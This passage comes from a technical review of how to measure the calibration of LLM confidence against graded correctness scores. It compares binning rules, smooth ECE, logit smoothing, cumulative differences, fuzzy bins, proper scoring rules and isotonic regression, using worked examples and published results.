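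The assumption is harder to justify for graded scores. Roelofs and colleagues justify it by arguing that, with unlimited data, classifiers trained by maximum likelihood should become more accurate as their confidence rises. But an LLM's stated confidence was not trained to predict ROUGE-L. A model may well be most confident in its short answers, which get lower ROUGE-L scores when the reference is long.

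In *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) used the sweep for all their calibration measurements on 30 open-weight LLMs. Correctness was binary, even for open-ended questions, where two people judged each answer and a third settled disagreements.

### Tests on simulated image classifiers

Roelofs and colleagues used simulated data with a known true calibration error to test which estimator comes closest to it. They started with the outputs of ten image classifiers, of four designs, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. For each classifier, they fitted one curve to the distribution of confidences and another to accuracy as a function of confidence. The two curves determine the true error exactly. They then drew 1,000 artificial test sets at each sample size and compared the average estimate with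 the true error. Throughout, they measured calibration error as the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy.

The confidences were highly skewed. According to the fitted curve, about 93% of one CIFAR-10 classifier's confidences fall in the highest of fifteen equal-width bins, compared with about 59% for one ImageNet classifier. Every binned estimator had a smaller bias with equal-mass bins than with equal-width bins, and the difference was larger on the more skewed CIFAR data.

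The equal-mass sweep had a mean absolute bias of 0.347, compared with 0.504 for the equal-mass debiased estimator. The paper doesn't give a unit, but it reports other calibration errors as percentages, so these are probably percentage points. The sweep's advantage was greatest with small samples. The debiased estimator was better for perfectly calibrated forecasters, where four bins or fewer would have been best and the sweep selected too many.

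The comparison favours the sweep in one respect, because the simulations never violate its assumption that accuracy rises with confidence. Every curve considered for this relation either rises or falls steadily, and the curves for these classifiers rise. The fitted curves are also only approximate. For one CIFAR-100 classifier, ordinary ECE was 23.1% on the real outputs and 19.7% on the simulated ones.

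The choice of estimator also affected which recalibration method appeared best. Roelofs and colleagues compared three methods on each of the ten classifiers, and treated the method with the lowest error according to the fitted curves as the correct choice. The sweep led to the correct choice in seven cases. The usual ECE did so in three, close to the 3.3 expected from picking at random. Ten cases are few, but the sweep was right in all three cases where the usual ECE was right.

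Even the better estimators can need large samples. In another simulation, with binary correctness and confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1, both the sweep and the usual ECE needed more than 10,000 answers to detect a calibration error of 2%. With fewer than 500 answers, they could reliably detect only errors above 10%. Tightly clustered graded scores can need far fewer answers. If a forecaster is 0.02 too confident on every answer and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, 100 answers make the gap four times its standard error.

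### When scores fall as confidence rises

The sweep fails completely when scores fall as confidence rises. Suppose 500 answers have a confidence of 0.91 and a mean score of 0.98, while another 500 have a confidence of 0.99 and a mean score of 0.92. The true calibration error is 0.07, the gap in both groups. With two bins, the mean score falls from 0.98 to 0.92, so the sweep goes back to one bin. Mean confidence and mean score are both 0.95 in that bin, so the estimated error is 0. Two or ten equal-mass bins would have given the correct 0.07.

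Noise can have the same effect even when scores rise with confidence. In the earlier example with confidences spread evenly from 0.9 to 1.0, the mean score rises a quarter as fast as confidence. With 1,000 binary scores, the upper half of the answers has a lower mean score than the lower half in about 18% of samples. The sweep then stops at one bin and misses nearly all the error. With graded scores whose standard deviation is 0.05, this reversal almost never happens.

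An evaluator can guard against the problem by recording how many bins the sweep selected. If it selected one, the result is only the difference between mean confidence and mean score, however many answers there are.

### Tied confidences

Equal-mass bins also need a rule for ties, where several answers have the same confidence. The six LLMs in Dai and Wang's study each gave only 15 to 28 different confidence values, so hundreds of answers can share one value. Nguyen and O'Connor's algorithm cuts the sorted list at fixed positions and has no such rule, so which bin a tied answer goes into depends on how the software orders ties.

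Suppose 1,000 answers all have a confidence of 0.95 and 85% are right, so the gap is 0.10. If the wrong answers come first in the list, some bins contain only wrong answers and have a gap of 0.95, while the others contain only right answers and have a gap of 0.05. The measured error is 0.15 × 0.95 + 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.185. This can easily happen by accident, since sorting pairs of confidence and correctness in Python breaks ties by correctness and puts the wrong answers first.

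The table compares this with two better rules and includes a calibrated forecaster, for whom 95% of the answers are right. The random-order figures are averages over many shuffles.

| Treatment of ties | 85% right, 10 bins | 85% right, 20 bins | 95% right, 10 bins | 95% right, 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong answers first | 0.180 | 0.185 | 0.090 | 0.095 |
| random order | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.016 | 0.024 |
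| one bin per distinct value | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |

Ordering identical forecasts at random removes the systematic error, but it still splits them into separate bins and adds up their chance differences. Grouping forecasts by distinct value avoids this. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) recommends it for forecasters known to use only a few values, such as the Finnish weather service, whose rain forecasts came in steps of 10%.

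Grouping answers by exact confidence value works badly when the confidences are nearly all different, as token probabilities usually are. Each answer then has its own bin, and ECE becomes the average absolute difference between confidence and score. For a calibrated forecaster with confidences near 0.95 and binary correctness, ECE is about 0.095. Rare confidence values cause the same problem to a lesser degree, and an evaluator can reduce it by merging them with neighbouring values.

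Another option is to set the bin edges at percentiles of the confidence and assign answers to bins by value. This keeps tied answers together, but the bins no longer have equal mass. With ten bins, if a third of the answers have a confidence of exactly 0.90, at least three of the nine inner edges fall on 0.90, and the bins between them are empty.

Tied confidences can also distort the ECE from equal-mass bins when scores are graded. Forecaster B gives all 1,000 invented answers a confidence of 0.83, equal to their mean score, so its ECE should be 0. But if the software breaks ties by score, ten equal-mass bins give an ECE of 0.204, the same as sorting the answers by score instead of confidence.

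### Smooth ECE

Kernel smoothing replaces bins with weights that fall off gradually with distance, so that no answer's contribution depends on which side of an edge it lies. Błasiok and Nakkiran define smooth ECE at a smoothing width σ as

smECE_σ = ∫₀¹ | (1/n) Σ_i K_σ(t, C_i) × (S_i − C_i) | dt

K_σ(t, C_i) is a bell curve of width σ centred on the confidence C_i. Any part of the curve that would extend below 0 or above 1 is folded back inside that range. This matters when confidences cluster near 1, because half of the curve around a confidence of 1 would otherwise be lost. The formula averages the signed gaps at each point t, weighted by the curves, and then adds up the absolute values of these averages along the scale.

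A wider curve lets more opposing errors cancel, so smECE_σ can only stay the same or fall as σ rises. Błasiok and Nakkiran report the value at the one width where smECE_σ equals σ, which leaves the user nothing to set. A program can find this width by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

In the tied example, every answer has the same confidence and the average gap is −0.10, so smooth ECE is 0.10 at every width. In the reversed example, which made the sweep return 0, smooth ECE is about 0.042. The true calibration error there is 0.07, but smooth ECE approximates the smallest average change in confidence that would make the forecaster calibrated. Changing every confidence to 0.95 would do this with an average change of only 0.04. If d is the smallest such change, smooth ECE always lies between d/2 and 2√d. The proof is for binary correctness, but by the coin-toss argument, smooth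 ECE stays within the limits set by the matching binary problem.

Smooth ECE uses the same smoothing width across the whole confidence scale, which can be a drawback when confidences are skewed. If smooth ECE is 0.10, the width is also 0.10, as wide as the region from 0.9 to 1.0, so opposing errors within that region largely cancel.

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes another measure called smooth ECE, which uses a fixed smoothing width of 0.01. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) draws a smoothed reliability diagram with a fixed width of 0.1, using estimated labels in place of observed outcomes, and finds that it mostly agrees with the binned version. A width of 0.1 would blur nearly all the detail in confidences clustered above 0.9.

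A poorly chosen width can also distort the measured error. Roelofs and colleagues tested a different kernel estimator, which sets its width by a rule of thumb. It had the least bias for perfectly calibrated forecasters but by far the most for forecasters that resembled the real classifiers.

*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both smooth ECE and ordinary ECE for six LLMs, and some of the pairs are hard to reconcile with the definition of smooth ECE. One method has an ECE of 0.997 and a smooth ECE of 0.396. An ECE that high suggests that nearly every claim was wrong and had a confidence near 1, in which case smooth ECE should also be close to 1. Elsewhere in the table, smooth ECE is almost exactly half of ECE, for example 0.121 against 0.242. Software that omitted the folding at the end of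 the scale would produce this halving, but that omission alone would not explain the 0.396.

### Smoothing on the logit scale

*How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) begins with an extreme case of tied confidences. Two kinds of answers both have a confidence of 0.5, but one kind is always right and the other always wrong. The true calibration error is 0. If the confidence of the wrong answers rises and that of the right answers falls, both very slightly, the error jumps to about 0.5 because the two kinds no longer share a confidence value.

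The paper's remedy is to blur the confidences before measuring. It converts each confidence c to its logit, log(c / (1 − c)), adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and converts the result back to a confidence C′. Logit-smoothed ECE is the calibration error of this noisy confidence:

LS-ECE = E[ | E[S | C′] − C′ | ]

A smoothed calibration measure estimates the expected score at a given logit by averaging the scores of answers with similar logits, giving more weight to closer ones. This works equally well with graded scores.

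The logit scale suits confidences that cluster near 1 because it stretches that end of the range. The distance from 0.91 to 0.99 is 2.28 on the logit scale, but the distance from 0.50 to 0.58 is only 0.32. The same amount of noise on the logit scale therefore blurs high confidences much less.

However, the user has to choose σ, and the noise adds error. A forecaster who always says 0.95 and is right 95% of the time has a true calibration error of 0, but with σ at 0.5, the logit-smoothed error is about 0.02. Smooth ECE avoids this added error by smoothing the gaps S − C instead of moving the confidences. A confidence of exactly 1 also has an infinite logit, so software must first replace it with a slightly lower number, and the choice of number matters if a model often gives a confidence of 100%.

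On image classifiers, logit-smoothed ECE was close to ordinary binned ECE, which suggests that sudden jumps in binned ECE rarely matter for these models. But image classifiers give many different confidences, so the result may not extend to the confidences LLMs state, which often repeat the same few values.

### Cumulative differences

Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, avoid both bins and smoothing widths. They sort the answers by confidence and keep a running total of the gaps:

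A_k = (1/n) Σ_{j ≤ k} (S_j − C_j)

On a plot of A_k against the share of answers counted so far, the slope of any stretch is the average gap in that stretch. A calibrated forecaster produces a nearly flat line. The paper summarizes the plot by its largest distance from 0, or by the difference between its highest and lowest points.

This measure has no parameters to tune, but the order of tied answers can affect the result. The paper orders them randomly. If the wrong answers come first in the example with 85% right, the total falls to −0.1425 before it rises to −0.10, and the largest distance is too high by 0.0425. Reading the total only after each complete group of tied answers would prevent this.

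The results are on a different scale from ECE. In the reversed example, the total rises to 0.035 over the first 500 answers and returns to 0 over the next 500, so the largest distance is half the true calibration error. If over- and underconfidence alternated over ten groups of equal size with equal gaps, the largest distance would be a tenth of the true error. The measure works best for errors that persist over a long stretch of the confidence scale.

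The running total itself works for graded scores, but the usual significance test needs a change. The test compares the largest distance with the standard deviation of the final total, σ_n. For binary correctness and a calibrated forecaster, the variance is

σ_n² = (1/n²) Σ_j C_j (1 − C_j)

With many answers, the largest distance then averages about 1.25 × σ_n. The formula for σ_n² assumes right-or-wrong outcomes. Graded scores usually vary less, so the formula makes the test too lenient for them.

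Suppose 1,000 answers have confidences of 0.95 and graded scores with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the largest distance is 0.005. The binary formula gives a σ_n of 0.0069 and an average largest distance of 0.0086 for a calibrated forecaster, so 0.005 looks like noise. But the actual σ_n is 0.0016, so a calibrated forecaster would reach 0.005 only about 0.3% of the time. Replacing C_j(1 − C_j) in the formula with the squared difference (S_j − C_j)² corrects the test for graded scores.

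Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prove that their measures approach 0 for a calibrated forecaster as the sample grows, whereas binned errors stay above 0 if the number of answers per bin stays limited. Their binned errors weight each bin by its width instead of by the number of answers in it. When confidences cluster near 1, a wide bin with only a few answers would dominate the total, so this weighting exaggerates the problem compared with ordinary ECE.

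### Fuzzy bins

Bihani and Rayz (2023) keep the bins, but their fuzzy calibration error lets an answer near an edge belong partly to the bins on both sides. An answer's membership in a bin is a trapezoidal function of its confidence, equal to 1 in the middle of the bin and falling to 0 across each edge. Each bin's mean confidence and mean score are weighted by membership, as is the final average of the gaps between them. These steps apply directly to graded scores. The user still has to choose the number of bins and the slope of the edges.

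Researchers trained the language model BERT to classify news articles, film reviews and newsgroup posts, using 100 to 10,000 training examples. In nine of twelve settings, fuzzy calibration error varied less than ECE when the number of bins changed. It was higher than ECE in all twelve, often by a wide margin. For film reviews with 10,000 training examples, fuzzy calibration error was 8.01 and ECE was 0.26, apparently in percent.

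Bihani and Rayz attribute the higher values to errors at low confidence that ECE overlooks. But they didn't know the true calibration error, so the fuzzy values could be too high. If each answer's memberships add up to 1, the error measured with fuzzy bins can't exceed the true calibration error with unlimited data, for the same reason that the error measured with ordinary bins can't. A difference as large as the one for film reviews would then have to come from either extensive cancellation of errors within the ordinary bins or noise in the fuzzy ones.

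### The measures on three examples

The next table applies the methods to three cases. It leaves out sampling noise, except where the noise determines when the sweep stops. "Exaggerated" is the earlier case, where 500 answers with a confidence of 0.91 have a mean score of 0.94, and 500 with a confidence of 0.99 have a mean score of 0.96. "Reversed" and "tied" are the examples above. The fuzzy bins have edges that slope over a width of 0.1, so an answer with a confidence of 0.91 belongs 60% to the top bin and 40% to the next one down.

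| Measure | Exaggerated | Reversed | Tied | What the user must choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true calibration error | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 | |
| ten equal-width bins | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | number of bins |
| ten equal-mass bins, random ties | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 | number of bins, rule for ties |
| monotonic sweep, random ties | usually 0.02 | 0 | 0.10 | rule for ties |
| smooth ECE | 0.026 | 0.042 | 0.10 | nothing |
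| logit-smoothed ECE, σ = 0.5 | 0.036 | 0.073 | 0.095 | σ, treatment of 0 and 1 |
| largest cumulative difference | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.10 | rule for ties |
| ten fuzzy bins | 0.012 | 0.028 | 0.10 | number of bins, slope of edges |

Ten equal-mass bins match the true error in all three cases because each case has only one or two confidence values and equal groups that fit exactly into the bins. With three bins, the middle bin would mix the two groups, and the measured error in the exaggerated case would be 0.02. The sweep usually stops at three bins in that case if the scores are graded with a standard deviation of 0.05. With four bins, the two bins in each neighbouring pair have the same expected score, so both pairs are in the right order only a quarter of the time.

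Smooth ECE is the only measure in the table that detects all three errors without any choice by the user. Its value can be well below the true calibration error, so it shouldn't be compared with ECE figures from other studies.

### One data set under five binning rules

An evaluator who can't settle on one binning rule can use several and check whether the conclusion changes. Khan and Misri (2026) did this in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* for Laya, a model that picks an answer from a list of options. They tested it on 1,065 artificial questions with labels from an LLM and scored each answer as either right or wrong.

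They compared the model's published confidences with two recalibrated versions. One version used isotonic regression, and the other used temperature scaling, which makes a model's probabilities more or less extreme by adjusting a single number. They fitted each method separately to four groups of questions, defined by question type and number of options. The figures are the average ECE of the four groups.

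| Binning rule | Published | Isotonic | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 equal-width bins | 0.133 | 0.096 | 0.065 |
| 10 equal-width bins | 0.143 | 0.108 | 0.073 |
| 15 equal-width bins | 0.149 | 0.111 | 0.085 |
| 20 equal-width bins | 0.156 | 0.116 | 0.090 |
| 10 equal-mass bins | 0.141 | 0.105 | 0.091 |

The published confidences range from 0.133 to 0.156, but the three versions rank in the same order under every rule. Temperature scaling's lead over isotonic regression is less stable, shrinking from 0.035 with ten equal-width bins to 0.014 with ten equal-mass bins.

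That lead also depends on how the researchers divided the data. They fitted each recalibration on four-fifths of the questions and applied it to the rest, in rotation, and all the figures in the table come from one such division. Across ten other divisions, with ten equal-width bins, isotonic regression averaged 0.074 and temperature scaling 0.078, so the order reversed, but by less than the variation between divisions. Both were still far better than the published confidences. If five binning rules agree on a ranking, the binning didn't produce it, but chance still could have, because all five use the same answers and confidences.

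## Proper scoring rules for graded correctness

A proper scoring rule is a penalty whose expected value is lowest when a forecaster reports its true belief. The best-known example is squared error, the average of (C − S)², which statisticians call the Brier score when correctness is binary. Squared error needs no bins because it compares each answer's confidence with that answer's score.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense write that the Brier score assumes discrete outcomes, so free-form answers would first have to be labeled correct or incorrect. The Brier score is usually defined for binary outcomes, but the proof that squared error is proper works for any correctness score between 0 and 1.

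### Why squared error is lowest at the expected score

Suppose a forecaster has to give a single number c for an answer whose score S is still unknown. Let m be the expected score. The error then has two pieces:

S − c = (S − m) + (m − c)

Squaring both sides and taking the average gives

E[(S − c)²] = E[(S − m)²] + 2(m − c) × E[S − m] + (m − c)²

The middle term is 0, because S − m averages 0 by the definition of m. The first term is the variance of S, so

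E[(S − c)²] = Var(S) + (m − c)²

The forecaster cannot change the variance. The second term is 0 when c = m and positive otherwise, so the best forecast is the expected score, whether or not S is limited to 0 and 1.

*Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* calls a penalty with this property consistent for the mean. Strictly, "proper" applies to penalties for forecasts of a whole distribution. The two concepts are equivalent for binary correctness, because the probability of a correct answer determines the whole distribution.

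### Calibration and remaining variance

The same equation holds for all the answers that share a confidence. Setting c to that confidence and m to their expected score, then averaging over all confidences, gives

E[(C − S)²] = E[(C − E[S | C])²] + E[Var(S | C)]

The first term, the calibration part, is the average squared gap between confidence and expected score. It is 0 only for a mean-calibrated forecaster. The second term is the variance that remains among the scores of answers with the same confidence. It is small when the forecaster separates good answers from poor ones.

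Here are both parts for the five forecasters and the 1,000 invented answers, of which 600 score 1.0, 250 score 0.8 and 150 score 0.2:

| Forecaster | ECE | Calibration part | Remaining variance | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (always 1.0) | 0.17 | 0.0289 | 0.0771 | 0.106 |
| B (always 0.83) | 0 | 0 | 0.0771 | 0.0771 |
| C (0.90, 0.75 or 0.40) | 0.1025 | 0.0126 | 0 | 0.0126 |
| D (the exact score) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
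| E (mean score of five groups) | 0 | 0 | 0.0648 | 0.0648 |

B has a lower ECE than C, but C's squared error is about a sixth of B's. C's confidences are somewhat wrong, but answers with the same confidence all have the same score, so variance in the scores adds nothing to C's squared error. B's confidence is right on average, but its squared error includes the full variance of the scores.

A common objection is that squared error mixes calibration with the ability to tell answers apart. Liu, Brahma and Henao (2026), in *Calibrating Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Summarization*, warn that a model can have a low squared error and still be poorly calibrated. C, for example, is worse calibrated than B and E but has a lower squared error than either.

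Whether this is a drawback depends on how the confidences will be used. Someone who averages them to estimate the average quality of the answers mainly needs good calibration. B's mean confidence equals the true mean score, while C's is 0.7875, about 0.04 too low. Someone choosing a forecaster for further use should prefer C, because it is easy to recalibrate. Changing its confidences of 0.90, 0.75 and 0.40 to 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2 reduces its squared error to 0. Recalibration can't improve B, because B gives every answer the same confidence and that value is already the best constant. Reporting both parts alongside the total serves both users.

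### Absolute error and log loss

Some reasonable-looking penalties are not minimized at the expected score. Absolute error, the average of |C − S|, is lowest at the median, which is why it ranked A above B earlier. Raising a constant forecast c by a tiny amount adds that amount to the error of every answer that scores c or less and subtracts it from the error of every answer that scores more. Raising c therefore lowers the average error as long as more than half of the scores are above c.

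Forecasters who can distinguish between answers face the same incentive. In the first three of E's five groups, more than half of the answers are perfect, and in the fourth exactly half are. E could lower its absolute error from 0.186 to 0.150 by claiming 1.0 for these four groups and 0.80 for the last. This would raise its ECE from 0 to 0.13 and its squared error from 0.065 to 0.085.

Log loss has its minimum in the right place. For binary correctness, the penalty is −ln C if the answer is right and −ln(1 − C) if it is wrong. A graded score can weight the two:

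−S ln C − (1 − S) ln(1 − C)

If the expected score is m, a forecast of c has an expected penalty of −m ln c − (1 − m) ln(1 − c). Its slope with respect to c is (c − m) / (c(1 − c)), which is negative when c is below m and positive when c is above m, so the expected penalty is lowest at c = m, as with squared error.

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.106 | 0.170 | infinite |
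| B | 0.077 | 0.204 | 0.456 |
| C | 0.013 | 0.103 | 0.279 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.200 |
| E | 0.065 | 0.186 | 0.413 |

Squared error and log loss put the forecasters in the same order, with D first and A last. Absolute error moves A ahead of both E and B. D's log loss is 0.200 rather than 0 because the penalty for an answer that scores 0.8 is positive even when the confidence is exactly 0.8. This 0.200 is the minimum for every forecaster, so only the differences between forecasters matter.

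The weakness of log loss is that the penalty is infinite when a confidence is exactly 1 and the score is even slightly lower. At that confidence, a single ROUGE-L score of 0.95 makes the average infinite, although it adds only 0.0025 to that answer's squared error. Software usually avoids this by replacing 1 with a slightly lower number, but the result then depends on the number chosen. A's log loss is about 1.2 if the replacement is 0.999 and about 2.3 if it is 0.999999. The choice has a large effect for models that often give a confidence of 1, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in Dai and Wang's study.

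*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) also lists misclassification error, which depends only on whether the confidence is on the correct side of 0.5. It is proper for binary correctness, but many different forecasts share the lowest penalty. When nearly all confidences are above 0.5, different forecasters get nearly the same score.

### Scoring a forecast of the whole distribution

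A forecaster who gives a probability for every possible score needs a different penalty. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is a natural choice. Let F(t) be the forecast probability that the score is t or lower. Then

CRPS = ∫₀¹ (F(t) − 1[S ≤ t])² dt

where 1[S ≤ t] is 1 if the score turned out to be t or lower, and 0 otherwise. At any one threshold t, the expression inside the integral is an ordinary Brier score for the question of whether the score stays at or below t. The CRPS adds these up over all thresholds, so nobody has to choose one. By the proof for squared error, the expected penalty at each threshold is lowest when F(t) is the true probability. A forecaster therefore minimizes the expected total by reporting the true distribution.

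One forecast gives each of the 1,000 answers a 60% chance of scoring 1.0, a 25% chance of 0.8 and a 15% chance of 0.2. F is 0 below 0.2, 0.15 from 0.2 to 0.8, and 0.40 from 0.8 up to 1. Because these probabilities match the actual shares, the average penalty at each threshold is F(1 − F). The CRPS is then 0.6 × 0.15 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.1245. The table compares this CRPS with those of other forecasts and with ECE-M, the level-by-level measure that Yukun Huang and colleagues used for long answers.

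| Forecast | ECE-M | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| certainly 0 | 0.445 | 0.830 |
| certainly 0.8 | 0.570 | 0.210 |
| certainly 1.0 | 0.325 | 0.170 |
| 60% for 1.0, 25% for 0.8, 15% for 0.2 | 0 | 0.1245 |
| each answer's exact score, with certainty | 0 | 0 |

Unlike ECE-M, the CRPS grows with the distance between forecast and score, so it ranks "certainly 0" worst. It also distinguishes the last two forecasts, which have the same ECE-M although only one gives any information about individual answers.

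However, the CRPS needs a full forecast distribution. If a forecaster puts all the probability on one value c, the integrand is 1 between c and S and 0 elsewhere, so the CRPS equals |c − S|. An evaluator who treats a single confidence number as this kind of forecast is therefore using absolute error again, which ranks A ahead of B.

### Skill scores near the ceiling

When nearly all answers are good, squared error is small for almost any forecaster who gives high confidences. In the earlier case, with 900 answers scoring 1.0 and 100 scoring 0.8, A's squared error is only 0.004, but a constant forecast at the mean score of 0.98 would get a lower error, 0.0036.

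A skill score corrects for this by comparing the forecaster with that constant:

skill = 1 − squared error / Var(S)

The variance appears here because it is the squared error of a constant forecast at the mean. A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 matches the constant forecast, and a negative value is worse than the constant forecast. On the original 1,000 answers, C has a skill of 0.84, E has 0.16, B has 0 and A has −0.37.

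*Enhancing Trust in LLM-Generated Code Summaries with Calibrated Confidence Scores* (Virk, Devanbu and Ahmed, 2024) uses a skill score for summaries of computer code. It counts a summary as correct if it is similar enough to the one a human wrote, and about 10% to 30% were. If 10% are correct, a forecaster who always says 0.1 gets a Brier score of 0.09 without reading the summaries. For comparison, the paper cites the German weather service, which requires a skill score of at least 0.05 for a good forecast, and the website 538, whose World Cup forecasts reached about 0.13. Both involve outcomes that are hard to predict, so neither is a standard for ROUGE scores.

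Virk and colleagues define the reference as p(1 − p), the variance of binary correctness when a share p of answers is correct. For graded scores, this formula makes the reference too large and so overstates skill. On the invented answers, it gives 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.141 instead of 0.0771, and B's skill comes out as 0.45 instead of 0. Using the variance of the actual scores avoids this problem.

Confidences can be useful even when their skill is negative. In the example with 900 perfect answers, C's squared error is 0.00925 and its skill is −1.57, but relabelling its two confidences would raise its skill to 1. The low skill comes entirely from the calibration part, because small absolute errors in confidence are large compared with the tiny variance of the scores.

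The remaining variance can be split further to make this visible. It equals the total variance minus the variance of the expected scores E[S | C], which leads to

squared error = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

*Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* defines a general coefficient R* = (discrimination − miscalibration) / uncertainty. For squared error, miscalibration is the calibration part, discrimination is Var(E[S | C]), uncertainty is Var(S), and R* is the skill score. In the near-perfect example, C has the highest possible discrimination, 0.0036, but its miscalibration is larger, at 0.00925.

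### Isotonic regression in place of chosen bins

Squared error itself needs no bins, but splitting it into parts requires the expected score at each confidence, which an evaluator has to estimate. Isotonic regression does this on the assumption that expected scores never fall as confidence rises. It finds the non-decreasing curve with the smallest squared distance from the observed scores. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm calculates it as follows:

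1. Sort the answers by confidence. If several have the same confidence, replace their scores with the average.
2. Go up the list. If a value is lower than the one before it, pool the two and give both their weighted average.
3. If this average is lower than the value before the pool, add that value to the pool as well, and keep going back until the order is right.
4. Continue to the end of the list.

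A small example with graded scores:

| Confidence | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| After the first pool | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| After the second pool | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Final estimate | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The second pool averages 0.70, lower than the 0.80 of the pool before it, so the algorithm merges the two. This in effect leaves three bins, whose number and edges come from the data.

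Researchers have long used isotonic regression to recalibrate forecasts. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes its use for drawing reliability diagrams as recent. Dimitriadis and colleagues introduced this method in an earlier paper with almost the same title. Their main example is rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from July to September 2016. For one type of forecast, changing from nine equal-width bins to ten or eleven drastically altered the diagram.

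They also use the pooled values to split the penalty into its three parts. Miscalibration is the amount by which the squared error falls when the pooled values replace the original confidences. Discrimination is how much lower the squared error of the pooled values is than that of the constant mean score. In the example with six answers, the split is

0.0542 = 0.0359 − 0.0306 + 0.0489

Neither miscalibration nor discrimination can be negative, because isotonic regression finds the best non-decreasing function of confidence, and the original confidences and a constant are both such functions. This argument doesn't require correctness to be binary. Dimitriadis and colleagues proved the result for right-or-wrong outcomes and every proper scoring rule, and they expected the method to extend to averages of real-valued outcomes. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* makes that extension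 and applies it to two forecasts of butterfly numbers. Both were well calibrated, but one had much higher discrimination.

The rain forecasts show why the parts are worth reporting:

| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European ensemble of weather simulations | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| past frequency of rain | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 |
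| ensemble with statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
| purely statistical model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

The European ensemble had the worst Brier score, worse than a constant forecast would have had, mostly because it was poorly calibrated. Its discrimination was still the second highest, so it separated wet days from dry ones better than two forecasts with lower Brier scores. There were only 86 forecasts of each type, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

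Isotonic regression fits its pooled values to the same answers used for evaluation, so they follow some of the noise. Estimated miscalibration can't be negative, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will usually show a little. More data helps, but slowly when nearly all confidences differ. According to Dimitriadis and colleagues, the mean squared error of the estimated curve then shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3), where n is the number of answers, so eight times as many answers cut it to a quarter. If the confidences take only a few values, the same increase cuts it to an eighth.

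Equal-mass bins can match the slower rate if their number grows with the cube root of the sample size. In simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues, isotonic regression was still more accurate than every binning rule at every sample size. But all the simulated forecasters were calibrated, so the assumption of a rising curve was always true.

If the assumption is false, the method underestimates the error. In the reversed example, the mean score falls from 0.98 to 0.92 as confidence rises from 0.91 to 0.99, so isotonic regression pools all the answers at 0.95. The estimated miscalibration is 0.0040, and the true value is 0.0049. This is much closer than the monotonic sweep's estimate of 0, because the method compares the pooled value with each original confidence instead of averaging the confidences first.

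Dimitriadis and colleagues also draw a band around the diagonal to show how far a calibrated forecaster's curve would stray by chance. For small samples, they compute the band by repeatedly simulating right-or-wrong outcomes, using the confidences as probabilities. For graded scores, a band computed this way would usually be too wide and could hide real miscalibration, so the simulated scores need a realistic spread.

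### Group calibration of summary scores

Liu, Brahma and Henao tested isotonic regression on graded scores other than ROUGE. LLM-based evaluators can grade a summary for qualities such as conciseness or faithfulness, but they are expensive to run, so the researchers trained a cheap model to predict the grades and then recalibrated its predictions. They defined calibration as mean calibration, with the evaluator's grade as the score.

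The main data set, FeedSum, has 76,945 entries. The researchers divided it into four parts:

- They used the first 30% to sort pairs of documents and summaries into 256 groups with similar content.
- They used the next 30% to train a linear model to predict the grades from a numerical representation of the text.
- They used another 30% to fit a separate isotonic regression in each group.
- They used the last 10% for testing.

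The method works group by group because a prediction of 0.7 may be too high for one kind of text and too low for another. The researchers compared it with an earlier method that also uses groups but replaces each prediction with the average grade in its bin. They measured ECE with ten equal-mass bins.

On FeedSum, ECE and squared error usually led to the same conclusion. For the conciseness scores, binning lowered ECE from 0.094 to 0.052 and squared error from 0.098 to 0.088. Group isotonic regression lowered them further, to 0.048 and 0.084, but its advantage over binning is small compared with the variation of about 0.02 around these averages.

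The two measures disagreed when the researchers calibrated an LLM evaluator's scores against human faithfulness ratings from a collection called UniSumEval.

| Method | ECE | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| no calibration | 0.017 | 0.052 |
| binning by group | 0.010 | 0.047 |
| isotonic regression by group | 0.007 | 0.060 |

Group isotonic regression has the lowest ECE but the highest squared error. Liu and colleagues write that both methods improved on the uncalibrated scores in ECE and squared error, but in their table group isotonic regression has a higher squared error than the uncalibrated scores. The table prints 1 minus each measure, so the lowest number for squared error, which belongs to group isotonic regression, means the highest error.

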